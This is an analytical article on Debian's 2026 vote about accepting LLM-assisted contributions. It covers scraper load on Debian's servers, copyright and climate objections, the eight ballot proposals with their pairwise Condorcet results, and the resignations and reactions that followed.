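The defences have inconvenienced Debian's own users. Visitors now have to log in to browse ci.debian.net, which publishes Debian's automated test results. Phoronix attributed this restriction to LLM scrapers. For a time, the site also blocked anyone whose browser reported that it was running on Windows, macOS or iOS. One user found that opening the site on a phone could get the whole network's address blocked. Jackson was annoyed by the checks on packages.debian.org, which required JavaScript and then cookies. In a message quoted in a December 2025 reply, he acknowledged that "llm criminals" were hammering everyone, but called the checks undesirable and probably illegal in Europe.

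Work on packages suffered too. Christoph Berg (2026) wrote in *Jenkins and authorization* that he had put a password on the server that builds PostgreSQL database packages for Debian, because AI bots were overloading it. The login page displays the password, but requiring it was apparently enough to stop the bots. Aryan Karamtoth (2026) warned in *play.it-action for Debian* that Debian's tool for finding new upstream versions no longer worked for that package, even with a correct watch file. The upstream developers had blocked part of the internet from their code server to keep scrapers out.

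So Geiger was right when he wrote in Proposal A that scraping had made parts of Debian's infrastructure unreachable and forced it to add JavaScript checks. The problem has continued. After Debian's vote, It's FOSS reported in *AI Crawlers Are Bleeding The Linux Kernel Repo's Compute Power* that 14 of the 90 processor cores serving the kernel's public code site were permanently busy turning commits into web pages. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who helps run the site, counted about 40,000 requests a minute during one surge and found that the bots were solving a calculation much like Debian's. Kern had found in February that most scrapers didn't run JavaScript at all. If that is changing, his defence may not last.

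It is harder to say who is responsible. Some AI companies' bots identify themselves, and the wiki administrator could block Anthropic's ClaudeBot with one line of configuration. The bots he couldn't stop were disguised as ordinary browsers. In Fedora's discussion *Scrapers and ideas for how to deal with them*, the administrator Kevin Fenzi guessed that somebody gives away browser plugins and sells scrapers access to the computers of people who install them. He said this was partly speculation. If he is right, the buyers could be large AI companies, their suppliers or firms nobody has heard of. The harm to Debian is well documented, but nobody in the debate showed that the companies whose tools its contributors use caused the worst of it.

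### Authors' work and dependence on the companies

Vernon accused AI companies of taking content with "scant if any regard" for its licence while lobbying for permission to do as they like with other people's work. Even if a court found training lawful, authors could still reasonably feel exploited.

Levsen made this charge in June 2025, when members were discussing whether to accept free access to LLMs from the companies. In a passage that Ansgar Burchardt quoted, he said the companies "stole and steal from everyone" and were offering breadcrumbs to the people they stole from. Burchardt replied that free software gives everyone the freedom to study source code, presumably for any purpose.

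That reply is strong for free software, whose authors knowingly allowed strangers and companies to learn from their code. It doesn't address the novels, photographs and private websites that companies also collected, or the GPL's condition that others share their modified versions in return. According to *debian project 202504 summary*, a digest of the 2025 debate, Charles Plessy called commercial AI systems "copyright laundering machines" that turn the energy of free software contributors into proprietary products. A programmer can believe that training is legal and still see it as a way around the GPL's condition.

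Vernon also said that when people get answers from a chatbot, they stop visiting the sites those answers came from, so the sites lose newcomers who used to come to learn something and sometimes stayed. This is close to Richter's worry about newcomers, but it would affect Debian even if Debian banned LLMs, because people could still ask a chatbot how to install a printer.

Vernon suspected that many AI services were not yet profitable and that the companies wanted people to depend on them before prices went up. He disliked the slogan that people who are better at using AI will take your job, because he thought it used fear to stop people from asking whether they should use AI at all. But a volunteer can usually go back to writing patches by hand, so the risk of dependence is a better reason for Debian to avoid relying on one company's model than to reject a finished patch.

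### How much energy is involved?

In Proposal H, Levsen called the climate a "deal-breaker" and wrote that worldwide LLM use speeds up the destruction of the planet. The ballot text includes no energy figures. Estimates published in 2025 and 2026 support his claim about the industry but show that Debian's own share is tiny.

Google's engineers (Elsworth and colleagues, 2025) estimated in *Measuring the Environmental Impact of Delivering AI at Google Scale* that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, about as much as a television uses in nine seconds. The estimate excludes training, and the median doesn't show how much electricity the longest requests use.

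A coding agent uses far more electricity, because it calls the model repeatedly as it reads files, runs commands and corrects its mistakes. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Simon Couch (2026) estimated that his median Claude Code session used about 41 watt-hours, or roughly as much as 170 of those Gemini prompts. His typical working day, with several sessions, used about 1,300 watt-hours, which he compared to running a dishwasher one extra time. Anthropic doesn't publish energy figures for its models, so Couch worked from token counts and other people's estimates, and the true numbers could be quite different.

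If each of the 400 build files took one such session, the whole job would use:

400 × 41 Wh = 16.4 kWh

At the world's average emissions for electricity, this would produce about seven kilograms of carbon dioxide, similar to driving a petrol car for 40 kilometres. A return flight across the Atlantic, which a contributor might take to attend Debian's annual conference, produces roughly a tonne per passenger.

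The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that all data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. The agency expected this to more than double to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, mainly because of AI, and expected gas and coal to supply over 40% of the increase. These totals include ordinary computing such as video streaming and cloud storage. Levsen had told Burchardt that LLMs need "dozens of entire powerplants", and this holds up, since supplying the expected increase would take about 60 large power plants of one gigawatt each, running continuously.

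But if all 1,045 Debian Developers used agents as heavily as Couch every day of the year, they would use about half a gigawatt-hour of electricity, roughly a millionth of what data centres consumed in 2024. The total for data centres is therefore relevant to whether the industry's growth is a serious climate problem, but the figure for agents is more useful for estimating how much Debian would save by abstaining. The figure for a single prompt matters least, because few people write packages with one prompt.

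Ts'o made a similar argument about water in February, in a message quoted by Andrey Rakhmatullin. He noted that estimates for one AI query ranged from a 16-ounce bottle down to 45 millilitres or even 0.26 millilitres, whereas making a pair of jeans takes thousands of litres. He attributed the wide range partly to how the estimates accounted for training. The two lower figures match those that the AI companies Mistral and Google published in 2025 for answering a single prompt. They differ partly because Google counted only the water that cools its data centres and left out the water that power plants use.

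Ts'o also argued that if companies are going to train the models anyway, declining to use one saves very little. This is true of a single patch, but companies decide how many data centres to build based on how many people use their products, so users as a group do influence that decision.

Rakhmatullin added that Debian and other projects also spend more and more computing power on automated tests. Burchardt had been less polite the year before, when he listed in-person conferences and "rebuilding software just to observe that no changes happen". The latter was a dig at Levsen, who has spent years making Debian's packages reproducible.

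Levsen answered this kind of comparison in the text of H by asking, "How is this even an argument?" He wrote that if others won't stop, that is even more reason to make up for their irresponsibility. He is right that a larger harm elsewhere doesn't excuse a smaller one. But the comparison can also raise a question about priorities, and H contains no good answer to it. If caring for the climate is "self evident" in Debian work, as Levsen wrote, asking people to skip one long flight would save far more emissions than asking them to modernise build files by hand. People can reasonably reply that they value meeting each other more than they value LLMs, but they are then weighing benefits against emissions rather than treating emissions as a deal-breaker in themselves.

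### From a harmful industry to a refused patch

Even if all four charges are true, Debian needs a further reason to refuse LLM output. Critics gave three, often mixing them together.

One argument is that using LLMs makes people complicit in the harm. Vernon thought the companies were trying to "make us all complicit" in what they do. Geiger made the same case more carefully in Proposal A. He conceded that a single LLM session doesn't use massive resources or knock websites offline, but argued that people can use these models only because the companies behaved unethically when they built them. On this view, Debian would benefit from that behaviour by accepting the modernised build file.

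But Geiger's own proposal exempted upstream software, so Debian would have gone on accepting much larger benefits from LLMs. Jackson was more open about this in C, where he told decision-makers to expect "uncomfortable compromises".

Another argument for refusing LLMs is that Debian shouldn't reward the companies that provide them. In January 2025, Otto Kekäläinen suggested that LLM providers should give Debian Developers free access. Colin Watson replied that most of these companies' products did so much ecological and social harm that any use of them was unethical, and that he refused to use them. Even a free account rewards the company with a user and perhaps some good publicity.

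If the aim is to withhold money and users, contributors have to avoid the product altogether, whether or not its output ends up in Debian. Proposal G doesn't serve that aim because it would have let people question a model as much as they liked if they typed the patch themselves, which uses just as much electricity and pays for the same subscription. H and C fit the aim better, since both included a request to avoid LLMs altogether. It would also make sense to treat companies differently according to how they behave, and to treat models that run on a contributor's own computer as a separate case. Watson had "less fixed views" on locally trained models, but saw no compelling need for them. None of the eight proposals made such distinctions on ethical grounds. Hertzog suggested that Debian could discourage LLMs from companies that behave unethically, though he wasn't sure any good ones existed.

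Verhelst agreed with much of the critics' case. He objected to companies that ignore licences and force everyone to put up firewalls, and to the energy and cooling their data centres need. But he thought these problems came from how companies build and run LLMs today and could be avoided. Levsen said nearly the same in H, where he described the technology itself as "just maths" plus training material, and Verhelst found H closest to his own position. Their view suggests that, before Debian dropped its objection, companies would have to obtain training data fairly, make their scrapers obey robots.txt, and use clean electricity. A statement listing such conditions would have given companies a goal and Debian a reason to reconsider. H doesn't list any, and the clause Geiger proposed for the Social Contract doesn't mention ethics.

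The third reason is that Debian could set an example. Vernon wanted Debian to encourage other free software projects to reject generative AI, and Jackson's proposal asked everyone, "even outside Debian", to refrain from using it. This is the strongest of the three reasons because it depends on whether others would follow Debian rather than on how much electricity a thousand volunteers use.

### Should Debian take political positions?

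Hertzog doubted that anyone would. He said that if he were a politician, he would ban new data centres that didn't pay for enough renewable energy to cover their own use, and would forbid scraping for training data. But he believed Debian's statements have a "negligible impact on policy-makers" and didn't see how raising climate change in one would help. He also thought Debian had grown by focusing on technical excellence and staying fairly far from politics. He therefore put B and D first on his ballot, with F and H next.

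He is probably right about governments, but Vernon and Jackson were mainly addressing other free software projects, which do pay attention to Debian. Abhishek Prakash, writing in It's FOSS (*Debian AI Vote has Divided the Community*, 2026), expected the result to set a precedent and lead more projects to embrace AI. If so, a decision to refuse AI-assisted work could also influence other projects.

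Debian has also changed a company's behaviour before. It refused to distribute the KDE desktop because KDE was built on the Qt library, whose licence conflicted with the GPL, and it helped get Qt relicensed in 2000. In 2025, a participant in the debate on AI models recalled this and wrote that "there are battles we can win". But the company behind Qt wanted free software developers to use its product and could fix the problem by changing a licence. AI companies have far less to gain from pleasing Debian, and training a new model costs much more than changing a licence.

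Debian's record on political statements is mixed. In 2021 the Developers considered a proposal to co-sign an open letter about Richard Stallman's return to the board of the Free Software Foundation, but voted to say nothing as a project. In 2023 they adopted a statement on two pieces of EU legislation that would have affected people who publish free software. In spring 2025 the project leader, Andreas Tille, joined the "End of 10" campaign on behalf of all of Debian without a vote (Tille 2025, *Bits from the DPL*). The campaign encourages people to install free software on computers that can't run newer versions of Windows, and Tille told its organisers that Debian was proud to help with "protecting our planet" by avoiding hardware waste.

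Debian takes political positions, including environmental ones, and seems most comfortable doing so when the subject affects its own work. Scraping does. Debian's administrators know the damage it causes, its users have lost access to services because of it, and members on both sides of the vote are angry about it. Kern, who described the damage, seconded Proposal B, which would have allowed AI-assisted contributions. Debian could condemn scraping without deciding whether contributors may use LLMs. Climate change affects Debian no more than it affects everyone else, so a statement about it would carry less weight.

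Nussbaum wanted to keep the two questions separate, so he had proposed in February that members agree to disagree about AI in general. In the same message, which Bécue quoted, he compared arguments about AI to arguments about politics or text editors, in which people rarely change their minds. He also wrote that many members who found the tools useful kept quiet because a group of people attacked anyone who admitted using them.

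The comparison with text editors is poor because choosing an editor doesn't take a server offline. Politics is a better comparison, because people with opposed views on serious matters maintain packages together. Nussbaum didn't ask critics to give up their objections, and Proposal B acknowledged concerns about the environment, society and "aggressive or non-compliant" scrapers before allowing AI-assisted work. Haber's Proposal E mentions none of these concerns. Nussbaum regretted the omission after Proposal E won, according to the blog post *Will Debian succumb to the idiocy of its people?* (2026).

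Still, agreeing to disagree favours members who want to use LLMs, as the lack of a rule did in February. Antoine Le Gonidec, who had seconded A, C, G and H, resigned after the vote. He believed that fascism was backing the technology, and wrote that a "neutral stance" in the face of fascism was "active collaboration". Few critics went that far, but anyone who shares his view could not have accepted Nussbaum's compromise.

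## What did the vote decide?

Le Gonidec resigned over Proposal E, which most voters had found acceptable. In the official count (Debian 2026), 281 voters ranked it above "None of the above" and 126 ranked it below. No other proposal had as many voters for it or as few against.

### From ballots to a winner

Voters ranked the eight proposals and None of the above in order of preference. They could give several options the same rank, and any they left blank counted as equal last. Debian's software then compared every pair of options and counted how many voters preferred each to the other. With nine options, there are 36 pairs:

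9 × 8 ÷ 2 = 36

Hertzog published his own ranking, which shows how a single ballot counts in these comparisons. He put B and D at the top, followed by F and H, then E, then None of the above, with G, A and C last. His ballot therefore favored E over None of the above, G, A and C, but favored B, D, F and H over E.

The software first checked the quorum, which required 49 voters to rank a proposal above None of the above. All eight proposals met it easily, and even A had 144. The software then checked the majority requirement, which was 3:1 for A and a simple majority for the others. The last column of the table shows each proposal's result against E, with E's votes second.

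| | Above None of the above | Below it | Ratio | Majority reached? | Against E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 144 | 257 | 0.56 | No | 115–287 |
| **B** | 267 | 139 | 1.92 | Yes | 148–203 |
| **C** | 176 | 230 | 0.77 | No | 127–272 |
| **D** | 259 | 146 | 1.77 | Yes | 115–232 |
| **E** | 281 | 126 | 2.23 | Yes | – |
| **F** | 276 | 133 | 2.08 | Yes | 130–210 |
| **G** | 213 | 192 | 1.11 | Yes | 139–251 |
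| **H** | 225 | 176 | 1.28 | Yes | 154–244 |

For the ban to enter the Social Contract, 301 of the 401 voters who expressed a preference between A and None of the above had to prefer A. Fewer than half of the required 301 did. A would also have failed under a simple-majority rule, so the 3:1 requirement did not change the result. Geiger's decision to put the ban in the Social Contract may still have lost him votes, because some people who wanted a ban may not have wanted it there.

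A and C dropped out at this point. E then beat each of the remaining proposals, and its narrowest win was over B, by 55 votes. The other options form a clear order, with B second, followed by F, D, H, G and None of the above.

The vote compared options two at a time, so a voter who preferred A, C, G and H to E supported each of them against it. People who wanted to keep LLMs out therefore didn't lose by dividing their votes among those four options, as they could have if each voter had picked only one favourite. H came closest, losing to E by 90 votes.

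### More voters wanted G than no resolution

G, which barred AI output but let contributors consult a model, beat None of the above by 213 to 192. So among voters who ranked one above the other, a small majority preferred a ban on AI output to no resolution. If G had been the only proposal and everyone had ranked it the same way, Debian would have adopted the ban, though 11 voters changing sides would have prevented it. If Geiger's original proposal had been the only one, there would have been no ban, so the texts added to the ballot during the three weeks of discussion mattered a great deal.

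Many voters would have accepted either E or G. With 281 voters ranking E above None of the above, 213 ranking G above it, and only 425 voters in total, some must have done both:

281 + 213 − 425 = 69

So at least 69 voters would rather have had either a permission or a ban than leave the question undecided. They may mainly have wanted Debian to have some common position, as Richter and Nussbaum did in different ways in February and March, but we can't tell from the ballots.

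F and H contained nearly the same request to avoid LLMs, but only H based it mainly on the climate. F beat H by 225 to 155, which suggests that many voters who could accept such a request didn't want Debian to call the climate a deal-breaker. Other differences could also explain part of the gap, especially F's sentence on maintainers' freedom to refuse AI-assisted work.

G beat A by 230 to 95, but this had no effect because A had already dropped out. At least 69 voters ranked G, but not A, above None of the above. A was stricter than G about using models for advice and would also have changed the Social Contract, and it isn't possible to tell from the totals which of these put voters off.

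The results are even harder to interpret on disclosure. In E, Haber only encouraged contributors to disclose their use of AI, and E beat B and D, under which contributors "should" do so. Those wins suggest a preference for voluntary disclosure, but disclosure was also voluntary under F, which lost to B by 178 to 173. Three people switching from B to F would have reversed that result. F beat D by 189 to 164. If disclosure had decided these contests, B and D should have done equally well against F.

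These contests don't show what most Developers thought of disclosure, because voters were comparing whole texts that differed on other points too. F discouraged generative AI, while B allowed it under conditions. C had the strictest disclosure rule and failed, but it also asked people to avoid LLMs altogether and threatened disciplinary action over messages.

Of the 425 voters, 108 expressed no preference between B and D. Some may have agreed with Verhelst that the two texts were nearly the same, while others may have disliked both and left them blank.

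### Nussbaum's two splits

After the result, Nussbaum described the community as split 64% to 36% between E and the most popular ban, and 61% to 39% between E and the most popular text that discouraged AI. *Will Debian succumb to the idiocy of its people?* quotes his figures, whose basis is easy to reconstruct. The first pair comes from E's contest with G:

251 ÷ (251 + 139) = 64.4%

The second pair fits E's contest with H:

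244 ÷ (244 + 154) = 61.3%

F also discouraged AI and beat H directly, so it was arguably the more popular of the two. F and H had almost the same result against E, about 62% to 38%, so choosing one over the other hardly affects Nussbaum's point that the minority was large.

His percentages leave out people who ranked the two texts equally. If we include them, 59% of voters preferred E to G, 33% preferred G, and 8% had no preference.

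The 36% and the 39% each come from comparing two options, so they aren't the sizes of two camps. Hertzog, for example, is in the 39% because he ranked H above E, and in the 64% because he ranked E above G. His first choices were B and D, because he thought they gave the clearest permission for AI-assisted work. The 39% therefore includes at least one Developer whose main aim was not to discourage LLMs.

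Hertzog would like LLMs to disappear, though readers couldn't tell that from this ranking. Verhelst shared much of Hertzog's dislike of the industry but leaned towards H, and wrote in *Programming and GR 2026 002* that he saw "some truth and some falsehood" in all eight texts. Two people with similar objections can therefore take different sides in several contests.

How large the minority looks also depends on which options are compared. 36% of those with a preference chose G over E, but 53% chose G over having no resolution. Both figures are correct, and someone could make the critics look weak or strong by quoting only one.

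More voters preferred E to each alternative than the reverse, including every text that would have barred or discouraged AI-assisted work. This doesn't show that most Developers dismissed the arguments about copyright, reviewers or the climate. People who found those arguments persuasive could still prefer E because they thought a ban was unenforceable or would split the project, or because they didn't want Debian to take political positions.

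### 425 voters, or nearly 450 votes?

The official count was 425 votes. Techzine's *Debian project will not ban the use of AI*, which drew on the technology news site The Register, put the number of valid votes at nearly 450.

Both figures are probably right. Developers vote by signed email and can send a new ballot until voting closes, with only the last one counting, so there are usually more valid ballots than voters. Kurt Roeckx, the project secretary, lists ballots and voters separately in the table of leader elections that Debian (2026) published in April. In the 2025 election, 362 people sent 387 valid ballots. That difference of 25 is about the size of the gap between the two reports of the LLM vote.

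The figure of 425 is much more likely to be the number of people who voted than a count that includes replaced ballots, because including those in the final comparisons would have given some people two votes. This is not certain, since Debian's statistics for a 2006 vote listed 342 "votes tallied" but only 333 unique voters.

Debian also rejects ballots, and large numbers of rejections are normal. In the 2006 vote, 33 of the 381 ballots received failed the signature check and 6 more were unusable for other reasons. Roeckx's table lists 75 rejections for the leader election in April 2026, in which 347 people voted. Someone whose ballot is rejected can correct the mistake and try again, so the number of rejections doesn't show how many Developers tried to vote and failed.

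If 425 is the number of people who voted, turnout was about 41% of the 1,045 Developers, compared with 33% in April. More people voted on LLMs than in any leader election since 2010 except the one in 2021, but about 620 Developers didn't vote.

### What the adopted text changes

E is a position statement and does not change the Social Contract, the DFSG or Debian Policy. Haber's text on Debian's vote page ends by affirming that generative AI is "neither exempt from nor subject to special rules" beyond what Debian already expects of contributors.

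Contributors should check and understand what a model produced, be able to justify its legal status, keep confidential material away from outside AI services, and seek consensus before making bulk changes. They remain responsible for the result and don't have to disclose that they used a model.

Haber phrased all of this as "should" or "expected", never "must". He included no penalties and assigned no team to check compliance. News reports made some clauses sound firmer than they are. It's FOSS reported that sharing confidential information with outside AI services was "explicitly not allowed" and that large automated changes "need" prior discussion. Pogorelec called pasting embargoed security details into a hosted assistant "explicitly out of bounds", but the text allows exceptions for authorised disclosure. Proposal B was firmer on this point, because Nussbaum had written that contributors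 "must not" send sensitive information to untrusted providers. The difference may be small in practice, since a Developer who has agreed to keep a vulnerability secret is bound by that promise with or without a Debian policy on AI.

Pogorelec's overall description is more accurate. She wrote that Debian had "added no new gate" and had only restated the existing one. If somebody uploads a generated package with an invented copyright holder, other people can report the false entry as a bug, and the DFSG Team can reject a new package for it, just as they could in July, regardless of how the entry was produced.

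Existing rules also apply to everything that E leaves open. Haber mentioned the rules on licensing, copyright, software freedom and the acceptance of contributions. By rejecting A, voters only declined to add Geiger's clause, and E leaves the copyright questions open, so the vote didn't commit Debian to the view that LLM output meets the DFSG. Each package still has to meet those guidelines.

It is less clear whether a team may refuse all AI-assisted work, which Hertzog had wanted Debian to confirm. A contributor whose patch was refused only because it was labelled as AI-assisted could argue that Debian had just decided against special rules for AI. But Haber's text describes the project's position and does not require maintainers to accept any patch. F would have settled this explicitly.

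Developers disagreed about how much had changed. Hertzog thought option E basically kept the status quo, while Le Gonidec called it the most pro-LLM option on the ballot. Hertzog's description fits the practical effect better, since people were already using LLMs in Debian and no rule stopped them. But Le Gonidec had a point about the tone, because Haber credited the tools with substantially improving productivity and mentioned none of the critics' main complaints except the unsettled legal questions.

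### After the result

Nussbaum had proposed B and seconded E, but regretted that E left out the critics' concerns. In a message that Slashdot quoted without naming him, he wrote that Debian had a lot of work to do to accommodate "the very large minority" who would have preferred to ban or discourage AI. In the quoted passage, he didn't say how. A separate statement on scraping might be a start, since scraping had angered people on both sides.

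Le Gonidec had already decided to leave. He requested emeritus status, which is for retired members, on the morning of 29 August, a few hours after voting ended (the public record of the request is Debian's *Antoine Le Gonidec*, 2026). Bécue approved the request the same day. Le Gonidec's Debian profile page, also titled *Antoine Le Gonidec*, dates the new status from 22 September.

He first sent his resignation to Debian's private mailing list, then published it because he wanted people to know the consequences of the decision. He didn't expect any other Developer to follow him. He also wrote that Debian could replace him with "some agentic AI anyway", so nobody should pretend to miss him.

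Debian lost more than Le Gonidec's packaging work. He had been a Developer for only about 13 months, and he wrote in his profile that he hoped to share his experience with newcomers. The profile also lists him as the advocate (an existing member who vouches for an applicant) for two people, one who applied to become a Debian Maintainer in May and one who applied for full membership in July. Richter had worried that AI-assisted newcomers would use up mentors' time, but newcomers also get less help if a policy drives mentors away.

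People outside the membership also reacted. Joey Hess, who had left years earlier, wrote a post for joeyh.name before the count, saying that Debian would probably allow LLMs. He published it afterwards, adding "as expected". He no longer thought it was his place to steer the project, but described himself as still a passenger. On It's FOSS's social media account, some users called the distribution "Slopian" or "debAIn", and a few talked about switching to BSD, another family of free operating systems. These comments show that some users were angry, but they don't establish how many switched.

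After his win, Haber regretted "the loss of contributors", though he thought Debian would have lost people whichever side won. He called the resolution a "mess", considered it too early for a final decision, and suggested revisiting the subject in about two years (around August 2028).

His text would let Developers change the policy by consensus, without another vote. But more than a third of those with a preference would choose a ban on AI output over the current policy, so consensus looks unlikely, and a substantial change would probably require another general resolution.
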